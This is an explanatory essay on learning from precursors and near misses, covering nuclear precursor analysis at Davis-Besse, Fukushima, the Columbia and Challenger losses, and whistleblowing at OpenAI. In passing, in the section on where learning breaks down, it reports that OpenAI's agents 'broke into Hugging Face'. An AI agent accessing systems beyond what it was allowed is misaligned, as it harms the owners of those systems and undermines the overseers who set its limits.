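BP's refinery at Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year to learn from. Very few owners of nuclear plants have ever experienced core damage, the accident they worry about most, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. A short calculation shows that a record without core damage proves little about safety, though owners may be tempted to treat it as proof, as BP did with its injury rate.

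### What zero accidents prove

Suppose every reactor has the same small chance *p* of core damage each year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* reactor-years without core damage is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a record becomes. Statisticians usually set an upper bound on *p* at the value that would give the record only a 5 percent chance, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

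Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. The rule works well when *n* is above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but 3 percent would still be high for routine surgery.

For 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or one accident per 333 reactor-years. The United States had 95 commercial reactors in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so it accumulates 1,000 reactor-years in about ten and a half years. A decade without core damage is therefore just about compatible with a true average of three such accidents a decade.

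The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates the normal risk of core damage at one Ohio plant at about 1 in 16,000 a year. To demonstrate a rate that low from its operating record alone, the whole American fleet would have to run for 500 years without core damage. Even that figure is optimistic, because reactors share designs, suppliers and training and so are not fully independent trials.

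The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. Someone who planned as if 3 in 1,000 were the true rate might close safe reactors and replace them with something more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues, in general terms, that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use all the available information. For a reactor, that information includes events that progressed partway to an accident.

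### From a real event to a probability

These partial accidents are precursors, observed events that complete part of a known path to catastrophe. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began studying them for the NRC in the summer of 1979, on the advice of an outside review group. Its first major report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979.

A serious accident had already followed one precursor from that decade. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and a misleading water level led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there took more than two hours to find the problem,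 and about half the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The precursor program uses event trees. Each tree begins with something that disrupts the plant, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and branches at each defense according to whether it works or fails. Every path ends with the core either safe or damaged. Engineers estimate how likely each defense is to fail and multiply the probabilities along the path.

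Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The plant has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 10. There is also a 1 in 5 chance that nobody can restore grid power before the fuel overheats. (All these numbers are invented.) In a typical storm, the probability of core damage would be:

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1 in 20,000

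In this storm, however, the first generator failed to start. The analyst sets its probability of failure to 1 and leaves the others alone:

1 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1 in 1,000

The result is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the remaining defenses would also have failed, given what went wrong. The second generator did start, but the analyst still gives it a 1 in 20 chance of failing. Otherwise every event that ended safely would get a probability of zero, and the analyst couldn't tell how much the plant had depended on luck.

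The calculation changes slightly if a defense is broken but nothing calls on it. Suppose the first generator is out of order for three months and the plant has a 1 in 100 chance of losing grid power in that time. The probability of core damage over the three months is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million. With the generator in its normal state it would have been 1/100 × 1/20,000, or 0.5 in a million. The analyst subtracts the normal core damage probability (CDP) to find how much risk the fault added:

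ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP = 9.5 in a million

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The invented storm would be a significant precursor, and the broken generator in calm weather would be an ordinary one.

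### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In February 2002 workers at Davis-Besse inspected the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel and found three cracked and leaking. One came loose during repairs because acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a cavity next to it, through 165 millimeters of carbon steel in the vessel's head, or lid. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. That nozzle's crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

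While the reactor was shut down, engineers found two more faults. After a pipe breaks, the spilled water collects in a sump, and pumps send it back to the core. Unsuitable paint and loose debris could have clogged this sump, which served both of the plant's supposedly independent cooling systems. Debris in the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) modeled the year before the discovery, when all three faults were present. Specialists estimated how big the cavity had been at the start of that year and how fast it might have grown. A computer then simulated many possible histories and checked whether the lining would have burst in each. The estimated chance of a large break during the year was 3 percent, about 6,000 times the normal figure.

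After a large break, tanks would flood the core, pumps would inject more water, and the plant would then recirculate water from the sump. If any of these steps failed, the core would overheat. The engineers estimated a 20 percent chance that the sump would fail and an 80 percent chance that the operators would then be unable to recover. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.0048, close to the 0.0044 that the NRC's model produced for the whole large-break sequence.

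For small and medium breaks, the engineers treated the high-pressure pumps as certain to fail when recirculating water, because tests had shown that even a little fibrous debris would destroy them. Adding up all the sequences gave a CCDP of about 0.0062. Subtracting the normal risk of 0.00006 left an increase of about 0.006, or 1 in 170, which was six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

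The engineers also ran the model with the faults taken separately:

| Faults included, over one year | Added chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Clogged sump only | 1 in a million |
| Vulnerable pumps only | 3 in a million |
| Damaged reactor head only | 600 in a million |
| All three | 6,000 in a million |

The faults together were about ten times as dangerous as the sum of their separate risks. A bad sump matters little in a plant that will almost certainly never need it, but the corroded head made Davis-Besse much more likely to need its sump. An inspector who assessed the sump and the pumps separately would have had little reason for alarm about either.

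The figure of 1 in 170 is far from precise. Other plausible assumptions gave answers from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 30, all above the threshold. The analysis took almost three years to appear, which was too late to help anyone decide whether to keep Davis-Besse running, though it could still help the NRC decide what to inspect elsewhere.

### Recent results

American plants must report certain kinds of fault and failure to the NRC, whose staff check each report for possible precursors. Hunter (2025) describes the results for 2024 in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. The staff received 165 reports, set aside 141 after a first look and analyzed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. They identified a tenth through an inspection finding on a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the plant had filed no event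 report. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their ventilation.

From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period. There were no meltdowns to study in that decade, but the precursors give the NRC some idea of where the danger lies. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, and both began with the loss of grid power. Their average risk was more than 60 times that of the other 72, so the number of precursors in a year is a poor measure of how dangerous the year was.

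Hunter found no significant increase in any type of precursor and concluded that the owners' efforts to manage risk were working. But with so few events, a real increase could easily go undetected. The program identified 16 precursors involving generator failures in the last three years of the decade, which equaled its highest three-year total, yet the trend was still not statistically significant.

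The NRC (2026) reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 qualified as an "abnormal occurrence," a category whose criteria take significant precursors into account.

### What the method assumes

Analysts can place an event on a path to an accident only if they already know the path. The NRC has called the type of damage found at Davis-Besse unforeseen. In late 2001 it had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which it wanted the nozzles in the reactor head inspected. Its concern then was that a cracked nozzle might shoot out. In the 2005 analysis, engineers estimated that this danger alone added about 6 in a million to the risk over the six weeks. For a full year, they estimated 50 in a million from this danger alone and 6,000 in a million once they included the cavity, the sump and the pumps.

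Once the engineers knew about the cavity, they could analyze it even though the cause was new, because a burst lid drains the reactor in much the same way as a broken pipe, and they already had event trees for that. If a new hazard leads to an accident that nobody has mapped, the analyst has no tree for the event, which is a particular problem for AI developers. The program can reduce this weakness a little. The NRC says one of the program's aims is to provide a partial check on the accident scenarios that the models predict. If real events keep following paths that are missing from the trees, the trees need revising.

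The failure rates may also be wrong. In 1975 a major study of reactor risk put the chance of debris blocking a sump at 1 in a million, with almost no explanation. From 1989 the usual figure for sump failure was 1 in 20,000. The engineers used 1 in 5 for a large break at Davis-Besse. Some of that increase reflected the plant's unusually bad condition, but research on other American plants had also found that the old figures were probably far too low. A sump almost never has to work in a real emergency, so analysts had little experience they could use to correct the figures.

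Finally, the analyst must know how much the failure of one defense raises the chance that another will fail. In the Davis-Besse model, one cooling fan had a 1 in 500 chance of being unavailable. If the fans failed independently, two would have about a 1 in 250,000 chance of being unavailable together, but the model's estimate of the chance that a shared cause would stop the fans was roughly 1 in 6,000. Engineers can estimate shared causes reasonably well when similar machines have failed together before, but they have much less to go on when the cause is something like an extreme flood.

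### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high reached the site, which the owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters. The water disabled 12 of the 13 generators, along with switchgear and many of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

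Counting ordinary generator failures would not have revealed this danger. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years and each of its two generators fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the plant will lose all three sources together about once in 50,000 years. Suppose also that a flood big enough to knock out all three comes once in 1,000 years. The plant is then 50 times as likely to be blacked out by a flood as by independent failures. A third generator in the same basement would make a blackout from independent failures 50 times rarer but would not reduce the risk from flooding.

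In 2008, three years before the flood at Fukushima, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, but managers doubted the assumptions and put off building defenses. There had also been a precursor in France in December 1999, when a storm drove water over the dikes of the Blayais plant and flooded safety equipment at two of its reactors. An analyst could have put the tsunami on an event tree, but the result would have depended almost entirely on how often such waves occur, and a few decades of reactor operation are too short a record to estimate that.

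The same tsunami also caused a near miss at Fukushima Daini, a few miles to the south. One power line survived there, and workers laid miles of temporary cable to restore cooling before any fuel melted. A precursor analysis of Daini would show how much depended on that one line, but before 2011 there was no such event to analyze.

### When incidents stop predicting accidents

René Amalberti, a French physician and specialist in human factors, doubted that past incidents help much to predict accidents in the safest industries. In *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001), he considered systems with fewer than about one disaster per million operations, such as the best airlines. Such industries have already used incident reports to remove most of the familiar causes. He argued that the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events, many of which look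 too harmless to report. Adding more rules based on incident reports may therefore only make the system harder to run.

Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes a related problem in aviation. An industry that learns mainly from things that go wrong has less to learn from as it gets safer.

Davis-Besse partly supports Amalberti, because two of its three faults were almost harmless by themselves. Analysts in the precursor program partly address his concern by looking for faults that overlapped in time and calculating their combined effect, but they can combine only faults that somebody has already found. The sump and pump problems had existed since the plant first started up, and engineers discovered them only after the damaged head had kept the reactor shut down for months.

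The history of nuclear accidents counts against Amalberti's claim. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident, and the flood at Blayais had something in common with Fukushima. But the relevant precursor is easy to pick out after an accident. A fair test would be whether analysts using only what they knew beforehand would have ranked these events near the top of a long list. The 1977 event would probably have ranked high, because it needed little more than higher power and a slower crew to become an accident. Blayais is a weaker example, since a storm in France is little help in estimating how often a Japanese plant will face a huge tsunami.

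### Learning from one event

An organization with only a few events can also study each one more thoroughly. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. One is to collect more detail about an event and let people with different knowledge and interests interpret it. The other is to imagine experience the organization has not had, including accidents that nearly happened. Precursor analysis is a disciplined version of the second, because the analyst starts with a real event and traces the other ways it could have unfolded.

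The figure of 1 in 170 measures how dangerous the faults at Davis-Besse were, but it does not explain why a leak went undiscovered for years. A detailed history partly explains this. Rust had been clogging air filters near the reactor since 1999. A maintenance planner saw only a need for more filters, and the staff kept replacing them without tracing the rust to its source. A chemist might have wondered where so much iron was coming from.

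Studying one event closely can also mislead. March and colleagues accepted that their methods might not produce valid knowledge or even agreement. People can agree on a story because it is vivid or suits the most powerful person in the room. An advantage of estimating a probability is that others can check each number used and see how much the answer changes if one is wrong.

March and colleagues also pointed out that a near miss supports two opposite conclusions. At Davis-Besse, an engineer could take the hole in the steel as evidence that the plant had almost had a major accident, or take the lining, which held, as evidence that the plant had more protection than anyone had realized. Each time the same kind of near miss happens without harm, the second conclusion becomes easier to believe, even if the danger has not changed.

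## Why NASA did not learn from falling foam: the loss of Columbia

For more than 20 years, managers of NASA's space shuttle program took near misses as evidence that the shuttle was safe. On most launches, pieces of insulating foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank, and many hit the spacecraft without doing fatal harm. On January 16, 2003, a large piece broke off 82 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in the front edge of its left wing. When Columbia returned to Earth on February 1, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure from the inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

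According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the way managers ran the program was as much a cause of the accident as the foam. NASA had photographs, damage records and worried engineers, whereas secrecy had kept the Chernobyl operators ignorant of their danger. NASA mainly lacked Reason's learning culture, because it did not act on what it knew.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

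The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, launched attached to a huge tank of liquid oxygen and hydrogen. Foam on the tank kept the fuel cold and stopped ice from forming. Workers sprayed most of it on by machine but shaped thicker pieces by hand over some fittings, including two "bipod ramps" where the front of the orbiter joined the tank. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so soft that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. The original design requirements therefore prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle.

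Columbia broke this requirement on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and needed more than 300 new tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known how much debris would fall, but Columbia had landed safely. Over the life of the program, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and repairing them became a routine part of preparing for the next launch.

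NASA had a procedure that should have prevented this. When managers classified an event as an "in-flight anomaly," a particular office had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers used this classification in June 1983, when a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, but they closed the case once workers had repaired the orbiter. The paperwork listed no correction to the foam. After another loss in 1990, engineers poked small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas, which they thought was pushing pieces off. Later experiments indicated that other mechanisms may have been involved.

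In 1992, two offices closed the case of a third loss of bipod foam for different reasons. One considered the damage an "accepted flight risk," meaning a real danger that NASA had decided to tolerate. The other considered foam loss no threat to safety. People increasingly confused the two labels, so a signed form no longer made clear whether anyone thought foam could destroy a shuttle. NASA also launched a shuttle that year without closing the previous flight's foam anomaly, which it had never done before.

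A 1990 study had offered a better basis for decisions. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of this risk. NASA praised the work but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it. The study also covered only the tiles, not the reinforced carbon panels on the front edges of the wings. Managers believed foam could not damage these panels.

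### The strike of October 2002

On October 7, 2002, the shuttle Atlantis lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of its left bipod ramp. The piece hit a booster rocket and left a gouge three inches deep in the insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. Managers had done so after every earlier bipod loss they knew about, but this time they refused. They asked the tank office to find the cause but set a deadline after the next launch, and later moved it to after Columbia's mission.

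The Board suspected that the schedule had influenced NASA. The agency was determined to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and stopping to investigate the foam could have delayed the launch.

On October 31 the manager of the tank project presented the case for launching the next shuttle. He pointed out in his slides that lost foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp. He also stressed that experienced workers had applied the foam, and he wrongly stated that the design had not changed. None of this explained why the foam came off.

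The record was also weaker evidence than it looked. By the rule of three, 112 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk as high as 3/112, or about one loss in 37 flights. Three harmless losses of bipod foam are even weaker evidence. If half of all such pieces destroyed the shuttle, it would still have a one in eight chance of surviving three in a row.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. Its calculation included both ramps, although only the left one had ever been seen to lose foam. It left out three earlier losses and treated flights without usable photographs as having no loss. The Board later counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures of the left ramp, a rate of about 10 percent.

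The managers agreed to call the foam an accepted risk and approved the launch. When they reviewed Columbia's readiness to fly, they did not discuss the October strike, because the rules only required them to discuss anomalies.

### The requests for pictures

The photo analysts found the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch. They had never seen one so large, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their chair, Bob Page, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale about having the military photograph the wing in orbit.

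Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which engineers had tested on pieces of up to three cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as big. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage from small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. For the carbon panels, a similar formula based on ice predicted that a piece hitting at more than 15 degrees would get through. On one possible path, the foam could have hit at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice.

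The engineers also explained away bad results, but they knew how uncertain they were. On January 21 they all supported asking for pictures. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed a manager in his own department, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The same day, a contractor's manager made a separate inquiry by phone to Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, who then called the military to ask how to get pictures.

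The next morning, Hale asked the military to start planning for the pictures, and the military began to identify equipment it could use. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures. According to notes obtained by the Board, she said at the time that even if they saw damage, they could do nothing about it.

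The engineers then heard that they needed a "mandatory" reason for the pictures, but without pictures they could not prove that they needed them. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Other team members told investigators they had feared ridicule. Authority stayed with the managers, whereas on an aircraft carrier it might have passed to the people who knew most about the problem.

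On January 24 the team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed the uncertainties. A slide with a title about the "conservatism" of the tests mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was far larger than anything in the test data. An hour later another manager summarized the findings in a few minutes at Ham's meeting, and nobody asked a technical question. A tile expert whom the managers trusted had already assured them that the strike would only require repairs after landing, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels.

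Ham had doubts about the October decision. On January 21 she emailed her boss that the reasoning for flying after the Atlantis strike "was lousy then and still is." But the Board concluded that by then she was thinking mainly about the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the reasoning failed.

Nobody had checked whether a damaged Columbia was beyond help. At the Board's request, NASA later found that the crew could have stayed in orbit until February 15 by conserving supplies, and that ground crews working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready for a rescue by February 10. The Board called the plan "challenging but feasible." It required early proof of the damage and a flawless countdown, and it would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

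### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986 after a similar history. The design did not allow hot gas to erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets, but this had happened on several earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that NASA had treated those successful flights as evidence of safety, when "erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

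The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather was forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. In both cases engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. But the Thiokol engineers were at least able to argue their case in a formal discussion of the launch. The Columbia engineers asked only for photographs, and the manager who turned down the request did not discuss it with them.

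Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision describes the normalization of deviance, an idea that also fits the high liquid levels at Texas City. The process begins when equipment behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers analyze the problem and find a reason to consider it acceptable, and the next flight succeeds. They then compare the next odd result with what they have already accepted rather than with the original design. After several rounds, they may tolerate something that would have stopped the first flight.

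NASA's response to a burst of foam loss in 1997 shows how past performance can replace a design requirement as the standard of comparison. Columbia returned that year with 308 dents, far more than usual. Engineers tried remedies over nine flights, and managers closed the issue when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level." The Board found that this was the level of earlier flights, which had never met the design requirement.

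Vaughan argued that the NASA staff had mostly followed their rules, although people often use her phrase for workers who get sloppy about rules. To the staff, each decision looked like careful engineering. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, relays her point that NASA's culture helped people see some things and, by doing so, kept them from seeing others. If she is right, stricter enforcement would not have helped much, and somebody needed to keep comparing each flight with the original requirement.

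Engineers must be free to revise requirements, since early ones are often too strict. A tank that never sheds foam may be impossible to build. But they should revise a requirement because they have learned how the equipment behaves, and a safe landing after the requirement was breached teaches them little about that. NASA could have fired large pieces of foam at a carbon panel at any time. Investigators did so after the accident and broke one open.

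### Experiments on near misses

Psychological research suggests that NASA's managers were not unusual. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked people to judge a project manager after a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants tended to treat the near miss as a success, although luck had played a part in it. In a second experiment, all participants received data about past failures, and the one group that also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

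A near miss can justify feeling somewhat safer. In a hypothetical case, suppose engineers think it equally likely that a foam strike destroys the shuttle one time in 10 or one time in 100, so their average estimate is 5.5 percent. After three harmless strikes, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 4.9 percent. Anyone who feels much safer than that is overreacting. Dillon and Tinsley distinguished the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and proposed that near misses encourage riskier decisions by lowering the risk people feel.

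The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a 2012 paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The researchers called this a "resilient" near miss. People are more willing to take precautions after a "vulnerable" near miss, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. Engineers could interpret both the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse and a foam strike in either way.

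*Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see them as warnings before then. This may help explain why NASA's photo analysts and managers reacted so differently to the same film. But people in near-miss experiments mostly make decisions about imagined hazards, with no budget, boss or launch date, so the results cannot show how much of NASA's error came from psychology and how much from pressure.

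In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the world's orbital launches. They found that organizations improved more after failures than after successes and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. A failed launch is hard to ignore and usually leads to an inquiry. If managers count a near miss as a success, they are likely to learn no more from it than from any other success. The study was observational, though, and organizations may also improve after a failure because they receive more money or fly less often.

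### Where learning breaks down

ESReDA divides learning from events into five steps: reporting, analysis, planning changes, making them and checking that they worked. An organization that does four of these well can still learn nothing if it fails at the fifth. The shuttle program failed in at least six ways, which also help us understand the warnings at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

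| How learning failed | Example from the shuttle program |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | Nobody spotted bipod losses in 1992 and 1994 until the Board asked for a review of old images |
| Not reported | During Columbia's flight, an engineer sent his worst landing simulations only to his managers and a few colleagues |
| Misread as success | Managers cited 112 flights without dangerous foam damage as a reason to keep flying |
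| Fixed locally | After the 1983 loss, workers repaired the tiles but nobody corrected the foam |
| Not acted on | Managers put off the deadline for explaining the October 2002 loss until after Columbia's flight |
| Forgotten | Managers did not repeat the inspection in orbit that NASA had ordered after a severe strike in 1988 |

A local fix resembles what the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called single-loop learning, in which people correct an error without questioning the assumptions behind it. In double-loop learning, they question those assumptions too. At NASA, this would have meant asking whether the shuttle should fly while its tank shed foam. ESReDA also lists procedures turning into rituals as a sign of failure to learn. NASA's anomaly process came close to this, because managers could complete the paperwork without anyone finding out why the foam fell.

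Organizations forget partly because staff leave. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wrote that organizations have no memory and that only people do, "and they move on." Columbia's last mission was the first on which Boeing's Houston engineers ran the Crater analysis without guidance from the experienced group in California. ESReDA replies that an organization can also store knowledge in its equipment, procedures and databases. But people have to use them, and NASA's engineers consulted its database of lessons learned only occasionally.

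Reason wrote in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that a learning culture is probably the easiest component to engineer but the hardest to make work. Any organization can set up a database, a review board and a form for tracking problems, and NASA had all of these. Reason expected organizations to have trouble acting on what they found. Grounding the shuttle would have cost money and delayed the space station, and the managers who had to decide whether to ground it were also responsible for the schedule. The safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding, which made it harder for them to object.

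NASA did not solve the foam problem immediately after losing Columbia. When shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA had learned to look for damage, and the astronauts inspected their heat shield in orbit. But the agency still did not know how to keep the foam on the tank, and it stopped launches again for almost a year.

### Hindsight bias

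Foam looks like an obvious danger to anyone who knows what happened to Columbia. This may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once the outcome is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes with different endings and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had been given as more likely than did people who had not been given that ending.

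The Board called the October 2002 strike "in retrospect" a "strong signal" of future damage, but at the time managers had many other signals to consider. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers allowing the shuttle to fly anyway. With so many waivers, investigators could have found one accepting the risk behind almost any accident.

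Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote and said before they knew the outcome. The three requests for pictures, the alarming Crater result and Ham's "lousy" email all date from before February 1. Investigators can also apply the substitution test. Many competent managers would probably have trusted the tile expert, but fewer would have canceled the requests for pictures without speaking to the engineers studying the strike.

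The Board also warned that investigators tend to stop once they have found the part that broke and the person closest to it. Replacing Ham and her colleagues would have left their successors with the same schedule, rules and belief about foam.

Comparing similar decisions that ended differently helps protect against hindsight. In December 1988, debris from a booster hit Atlantis during launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, and the commander thought the orbiter "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." One tile was missing, and a thick aluminum plate that happened to be behind it may have prevented a hole. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk or the military's cameras. But the people who ordered the 1988 inspection knew no more about how their flight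 would end than Columbia's managers did.

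## Speaking up inside AI companies: from OpenAI's exit agreements to legal protection

The engineers who worried about Columbia kept quiet partly because they feared ridicule. Departing employees had more to lose at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the few companies, called frontier AI developers, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to promise never to criticize it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars.

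### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that month, in a description quoted by Willison (2024). The promise lasted for life, and former employees broke the agreement if they even admitted it existed. Those who declined to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned). The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

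OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he wrote that he had not known about the provision "and i should have." Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read them. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

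The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was protecting a large sum of money, and the employee was not free to explain. Some whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. A member of Congress raised the complaint with Altman in a letter dated August 1, 2024, which Longterm Wiki has copied.

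### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because these laws deal with illegal activity and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

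- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Staff will have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
- Staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

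OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate" was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had opened this hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024.

By late 2026 OpenAI had met the first request and part of the second. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. It does not give them an independent expert organization to report to, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for European staff states that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

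### Whistleblowing and error reporting

Whistleblowers disclose what their employer is doing wrong, while people who report errors disclose their own mistakes, usually to their employer. Both happened at Vanderbilt. RaDonda Vaught told the doctors about her mistake, and months later an anonymous tipster told regulators what the hospital had not told them.

Reason's system depends mainly on people like Vaught. NASA receives more than 10,000 reports a month, mostly about small events, whereas that many whistleblowers a month would be a sign of serious trouble in an industry. Whistleblowers need a way around their managers and protection from retaliation, but people who report errors need protection from punishment for the error itself, because a manager may sincerely believe that punishing it is fair.

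Suppose an engineer at an AI company sets up an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, and mistakenly gives it access to a system it should not reach. She notices the next day, finds no damage and removes the access. Probably nobody will ever know about the mistake unless she reports it, which would let the company find out why it was so easy to make and whether other people have made it too. Most of the protections introduced since 2024 do little for her because she has no wrongdoing to disclose.

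### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but the section does not cover disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

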